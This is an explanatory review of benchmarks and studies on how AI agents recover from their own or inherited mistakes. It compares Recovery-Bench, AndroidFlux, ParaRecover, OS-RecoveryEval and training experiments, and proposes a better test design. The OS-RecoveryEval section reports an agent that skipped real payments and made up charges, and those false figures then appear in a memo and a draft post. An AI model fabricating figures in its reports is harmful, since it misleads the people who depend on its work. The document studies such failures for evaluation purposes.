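Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks, each run contains at most one mistake, and a run fails only if its mistake is not repaired.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a mistake | 20 | 60 |
| Mistakes repaired | 5 (25%) | 45 (75%) |
| Runs passed | 85 | 85 |
| Passes that include a repair | 6% | 53% |

The pass rate doesn't show this difference. But if a redesigned website caused a mistake in 20 more runs for each agent, and repair rates stayed the same, A would pass 70 runs and B would pass 80. If every run started with a similar mistake to repair, A would pass 25 and B would pass 75. Where mistakes are irreversible, however, A's lower error rate matters more than B's higher repair rate.

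Labelling the mistakes in these runs would reveal the difference, but the estimate of A's repair rate would be imprecise. It is based on only 20 mistakes, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 47%. An agent that made mistakes in only two of 100 runs would provide almost no evidence about recovery, even with a pass rate of 98%. Because ordinary runs test recovery least in the agents that make the fewest mistakes, researchers have built tests in which the agent starts from an already damaged state.

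### Recovery-Bench

Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) presented an early test of this kind in August 2025. Letta, a company that builds long-lived agents, had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt tasks from Terminal-Bench. It kept the failed runs and asked five stronger models to finish the tasks from the state the weak model had left. There were three settings:

- The new agent got only the machine, with no account of what had happened.
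- It also got a summary of the earlier actions.
- It got the machine and the full list of earlier actions.

The five models averaged 26.3% from a clean start and 11.2% from the damaged states. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best clean-start score, at 34.8%, but came third on recovery. GPT-5 came first on recovery, although it scored only 20.2% from a clean start.

The models did best when given only the machine, less well when a summary was added, and worst with the full history. Letta attributes this decline to the new agent being misled by the earlier agent's wrong reasoning and failed commands.

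The fall from 26.3% to 11.2% probably exaggerates the effect of damage, because the recovery tasks include only those that GPT-4o mini failed. If it had solved 8% of the tasks and the stronger models had solved all of those too, their clean average on the remaining tasks would have been about 20%. But this selection can't easily explain why GPT-5 overtook Claude, because removing the same easy tasks would lower both scores by similar amounts.

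A failed run may also leave nothing to repair. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined 596 failed customer service runs and found only 66 (11.1%) with a database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. The share was about 2% in the shop tasks and nearly 40% in the airline tasks, and it could be quite different for terminal tasks. In most of the other runs, the agent had stopped too early, so an agent taking over would have to finish the task but might have nothing to undo.

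The models in Letta's comparison are long out of date. *Recovery-Bench* (2025), a workshop paper, also reported GPT-5's improvement in the recovery setting. Letta's *Context-Bench* leaderboard was last updated in February 2026, but it ranks models on other skills and lists no newer recovery scores. Later evidence comes from other groups, which used different tests.

### Damage, hand-over and general skill

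An agent that takes over a half-finished task may struggle even if nobody has damaged anything. *ContinuityBench* (2026) measures this by interrupting runs at set points and resuming them from the same machine state. Across three benchmarks and two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, the interruption lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. Some of the fall in Recovery-Bench could therefore come from the hand-over.

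The same experiments only weakly support the idea that a full history does harm. A summary alone beat a summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 comparisons. If the two were equally good, the summary alone would still win at least 11 about a quarter of the time.

Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *AndroidFlux*, separate the effect of an error from the effect of handing the run to another agent. They took runs by 21 agents on phone tasks and located the first error in each. They then had other agents continue from just before the error and from just after it, with the same task and earlier history. The table shows success rates on 312 such cases. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

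| Agent | From the beginning | From just before the error | From just after the error | After as a share of before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-7B | 57% | 40% | 27% | 67% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 43% | 52% | 45% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 54% | 46% | 43% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% | 62% | 58% | 94% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 | 46% | 41% | 40% | 96% |
| Gemini Flash 3.0 in MobileRun | 80% | 70% | 67% | 96% |

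GUI-Owl-7B does better than Gemma when each starts the task itself, but much worse when they continue after an error. GUI-Owl-7B's performance already drops considerably when it takes over from another agent that has made no mistakes, and it drops further when there has been an error. Gemma does better when it takes over a correct start than when it starts the task itself.

The last two rows use the same model. MobileRun, a scaffold that helps the model reassess the screen and replan, raises success from 40% to 67% when the agent starts after an error, and from 41% to 70% when it starts just before the error. It makes the agent better at phone tasks in general, with no sign of an extra benefit for repair on these cases, although Lim and colleagues present it as their strongest example of improved recovery. On a smaller set of 65 human-checked cases, the model alone solved three fewer cases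 after the error than before it, and with MobileRun it solved one more, but these counts are too small to show a difference.

The error itself does little to lower most of the agents' performance. One reason may be that Lim and colleagues count any step that fails to advance the task as an error, so some errors only waste a step. The effect also depends on when the error occurs. On average across the agents they tested, starting after the error instead of before it lowered performance by 8.8 percentage points when the error came within the first three steps or so, and by 3.4 points when it came after at least seven steps.

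General skill also affects the results in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where agents took over desktop tasks immediately after an error. GPT-5.1 recognized the error in 33.9% of cases and completed 23.4% of the tasks. With Jedi, a small model that finds the right place on the screen to click, it recognized errors about as often (34.6%) but completed 55.8% of the tasks. The improvement came from better clicking, which the agent needed both to repair the error and to do the rest of the task.

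### ParaRecover

*ParaRecover* (Guan, Yin and Shen, 2026) scores the repair itself as well as the outcome. Its agents plan several tool calls at once, in a diagram that shows which calls need the results of others. The agent receives a plan containing an error and the results of the latest calls, and must work out what went wrong and write a corrected plan. A language model simulates the tools, and the corrected plan goes into further rounds to test whether the task gets done.

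The 10,626 cases combine agents' own errors with errors the researchers inserted. They cover 14 error types, such as a missing parameter, a wrong dependency or a redundant call. At level 1, the error is in the latest round. At level 2, it has spread over several rounds, or there is more than one error. A second language model scores the agent's diagnosis, the structure of its plan and the quality of its replanning. On a sample, its scores exactly matched human annotators' scores 81% of the time.

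These are some of the level 2 results, with scores out of 100:

| Model | Diagnosis | Replanning | Average of all three scores | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40 | 25 | 37 | 88.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 | 27 | 41 | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 42 | 59 | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76 | 54 | 67 | 94.1% |

The average scores range from 37 to 67, while the pass rates are all close to 90%. GPT-5.2 diagnosed errors far better than Qwen3-8B but passed almost exactly as often. So on this test a pass is very weak evidence that the agent understood what had gone wrong. But a low replanning score doesn't always mean the repair failed, because unnecessary changes and extra rounds also lower the score.

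The pass rates may be high because the agents corrected their plans in later rounds, or because many of the errors were harmless. Guan and colleagues broke down two models' diagnosis scores by error type, and both models scored lowest on redundant calls out of 14 types. A redundant call wastes effort but usually breaks nothing, so an agent can pass without noticing it. Running the same tasks from a correct plan would show how much the errors lowered the pass rate, but the main results include no such comparison. They also combine natural and inserted errors, so they don't show which kind is harder.

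### OS-RecoveryEval

Many of an agent's own mistakes stay hidden for much longer. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* with OS-RecoveryEval, which uses long desktop tasks, often across several applications. In one task, an agent had to audit a person's subscriptions. At step 14, it skipped seven real automatic payments and made up charges instead. About 50 steps later, the false figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post. To repair the mistake, the agent would have had to go back to the billing application for the true figures and correct both documents.

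Hu and colleagues collected 619 failed runs by six agents. For each run, annotators marked the root cause, which is the earliest uncorrected action that put the task off course, and repaired any unrelated mistakes before it. The researchers then restored each run at up to six points, from 0 to 25 steps after the root cause, which gave 2,250 starting states. Each agent continued from states in its own failed runs.

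The root causes stayed hidden for a median of 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the final step. Different agents noticed that something was wrong in 20% to 38% of the states. When they started right after the error and noticed a problem, they took 9 to 42 steps on average to do so.

The experiment also varied the feedback. The agent ran from each state once without help, once after a warning that an earlier error existed, and once after being told the error's location and type. The table shows how many runs completed the task.

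| | No hint | Told that an error exists | Told where it is and what kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 (383 states) | 69 (18%) | 93 (24%) | 141 (37%) |
| All six agents (2,250 states) | 102 (5%) | 145 (6%) | 226 (10%) |

The help agents needed depended on the type of error. Starting immediately after the root cause, they completed 48 tasks without a hint, 33 of which involved simple slips such as a wrong click. With the warning, they completed 15 more, 13 of them after misreading something. With the location, they completed another 23, including 19 that involved faulty plans, from which no agent had recovered without a hint.

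Finding the error was often not enough to complete the task. When the root cause was in an application the agent had since left, agents went back to it in 33% of runs without a hint and in 93% of runs when told where the error was. Only 9% of the runs with this hint completed the task.

These rates are low partly because of how Hu and colleagues chose the states. GPT-5.5 completed 85% of tasks from a clean start and 22% from its damaged states, but the damaged states came only from the tasks that were hardest for it, those it had failed in all three clean attempts. A root cause is also, by definition, an error that the agent failed to undo the first time, so the test excludes errors that it repairs easily. The 22% is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 repairs its mistakes. The comparison between hints doesn't have this problem, because the starting states are the same.

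The six agents ranked similarly from clean and damaged starts, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This differs from the reversal in Recovery-Bench, although each agent faced its own set of failures.

Hu and colleagues also report that recovery falls sharply once the screenshot of the original error drops out of the agent's record, which held only the latest 20 screenshots. Without hints, agents recovered in five of 247 states at 20 steps after the error and in none of 180 at 25 steps. Losing the screenshot is a plausible explanation, but five recoveries are too few to show where a sharp drop occurs.

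### Training recovery separately

If recovery is a distinct ability, training should be able to improve it without making the agent better at everything else. Xie and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, specifically on recovery. They let it fail at terminal tasks, saved the state of the machine after each failure, and had a stronger model continue from there. They first trained the small model on about 6,000 successful continuations. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using four ordinary tasks for every task that began from one of its own recent failures.

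| Version of the model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Original | 20.2% |
| After training on the continuations | 25.8% |
| With standard reinforcement learning | 28.0% |
| With reinforcement learning that included recovery tasks | 34.8% |

Including recovery tasks helped, although the gap between the last two rows is only about six of the benchmark's 89 tasks and could be partly chance. The gap also doesn't show that the model got better at recovery in particular, since it may have made fewer mistakes instead.

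Xie and colleagues report higher recovery rates for all five kinds of error they labelled, although the rates outside tool use were at most 32%. But their labelling rules forbid the label "unresolved" in a run that passed, so a model that passes more often, for any reason, will tend to get a higher recovery rate.

The model also improved on tasks where there was nothing to repair. On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest, its score rose from 73.3% to 93.3%. It may have learned to check its own reasoning, or the training may have made it more capable overall. The comparison is only with the original model, so standard reinforcement learning might have produced the same gain.

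Hu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on equal amounts of text, one on successful runs from clean starts and the other on recoveries from failed runs.

| Training | Success from a clean start | Success from its damaged states |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Clean successes | 13.8% | 0.35% |
| Recoveries | 24.5% | 10.3% |

Training on clean successes improved ordinary performance but not recovery, though a small gain in recovery would have been hard to see because the 0.35% recovery figure represents only two of 571 states. Training on recoveries improved both recovery and ordinary performance, and it raised ordinary performance more than training on clean successes did.

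The model trained on recoveries also continued from 175 states in failed runs by Kimi K3, a much stronger model that completes 66.9% of tasks from a clean start. It completed the task from 26 of these states, compared with Kimi's 21. The choice of states limits how strongly this result supports a difference between recovery and general skill, because they all came from tasks that Kimi had failed three times, which put only Kimi at a disadvantage.

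Ordinary training on successes therefore doesn't necessarily improve recovery. There is less evidence that training can improve recovery alone, and it comes mainly from the earlier experiments by Zhu and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning made a small model better at continuing after an error but no better at ordinary steps.

### Objections to tests that start from damage

Injected errors may be easier to see than real ones. Bu and colleagues compared real failures by 12 desktop agents with three datasets that developers use for training. The errors in the datasets were mostly low-level slips that are visible immediately. The agents' own errors more often involved misreading the situation or planning badly, and some became visible only several steps later. Simple slips caused 19% of the failures in OS-RecoveryEval, but most of the unaided recoveries right after the error were from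 these slips. A test of wrong clicks would therefore overestimate recovery on this kind of task.

A test built from real errors will underestimate an agent's ability to recover if the errors come only from failed runs. Suppose an agent repairs 70% of its mistakes and fails whenever it leaves one unrepaired. The mistakes that caused its failures all come from the other 30%, so a test built from them would leave out the mistakes it repairs. Researchers can avoid this by sampling mistakes from both passed and failed runs.

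An inherited error also comes from someone else's work, which could make recovery harder because the agent has to understand that work. It could also make recovery easier if the agent is more willing to doubt work it didn't produce. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect, in which a model rejected a false claim far more often when they presented it as an entry in the system's memory. Whether this helps or hurts recovery probably varies between agents, as it did for GUI-Owl-7B and Gemma. Inherited errors are a fair test for an agent that will take over other agents' work, but a poor substitute for its own mistakes if it will work alone.

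Damage may make the task harder for any agent, however good it is at recovering. The agent may have lost useful work or have fewer steps left, and some damage is beyond repair. Bang and colleagues deal with part of this problem by using only tasks the agent has already solved. They take a successful run, stop it partway, push the agent off course and let it continue. They then replay the rest of the original run to see whether it still works.

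Agents rarely returned to an earlier state unless Bang and colleagues asked them to recover. EvoCUA-32B, the best open model they tested, did so unprompted less than 1% of the time. Asking for recovery and showing the agent the screen it should return to raised the agents' average rate by about 18 percentage points. But this rate counts only restoring an earlier state, so an agent that finished the task another way would count as not having recovered. A rate below 1% therefore doesn't mean that the agent could almost never have completed the task.

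### A test that separates the explanations

The existing tests contain most of the pieces of a better one. It could work as follows:

1. Run the agent on many tasks and sample its mistakes before looking at which runs passed. For an agent that makes very few, add mistakes by other agents and report those results separately.
2. Save the machine just after each mistake. Make a matching clean state by replacing the wrong action with a correct one, so that both states have the same history up to that point and the same number of steps left.
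3. Confirm that the damage matters and that repair is possible. Replaying the rest of a correct run should fail from the damaged state, and a person or a strong agent should be able to finish the task from there. In robotics, *RePO-VLA* (2026) follows a similar principle by scoring recovery only after verifying that something has actually gone wrong.
4. Run the agent several times from each state, with full feedback and with reduced feedback. The reduced version might replace a detailed error message with "failed", or leave out a warning altogether.
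5. Score the runs with a final check that covers the damage.

Suppose that two agents produced these results:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Clean state, full feedback | 90% | 60% |
| Damaged state, full feedback | 60% | 54% |
| **Estimated recovery, full feedback** | **67%** | **90%** |
| Clean state, reduced feedback | 80% | 50% |
| Damaged state, reduced feedback | 48% | 15% |
| **Estimated recovery, reduced feedback** | **60%** | **30%** |

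The recovery estimates use the earlier formula, dividing success from the damaged state by success from the clean one.

C completes more tasks than D in every condition. With full feedback, this is because C is better at the tasks, even though the damage lowers D's completion rate much less. With reduced feedback, D's recovery rate falls to 30%, which suggests that it depends on clear error messages, while C keeps most of its ability to recover. D may be the better choice for repairing code with good tests, but C is clearly better for work where mistakes don't produce visible errors.

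AndroidFlux and OS-RecoveryEval each approximate part of this design. Lim and colleagues use natural errors and matched states before and after them, but they don't vary the feedback. Hu and colleagues vary the help agents get, but don't compare each damaged state with a clean one.

The full test would need about 350 independent damaged runs per agent to distinguish a recovery rate of 60% from one of 70% with reasonable confidence, even if the success rate from the clean state is already known. Repeated runs from the same state are not independent, so the actual number would be higher. Estimating the rate separately for each kind of error would require a set of runs that size for each kind.
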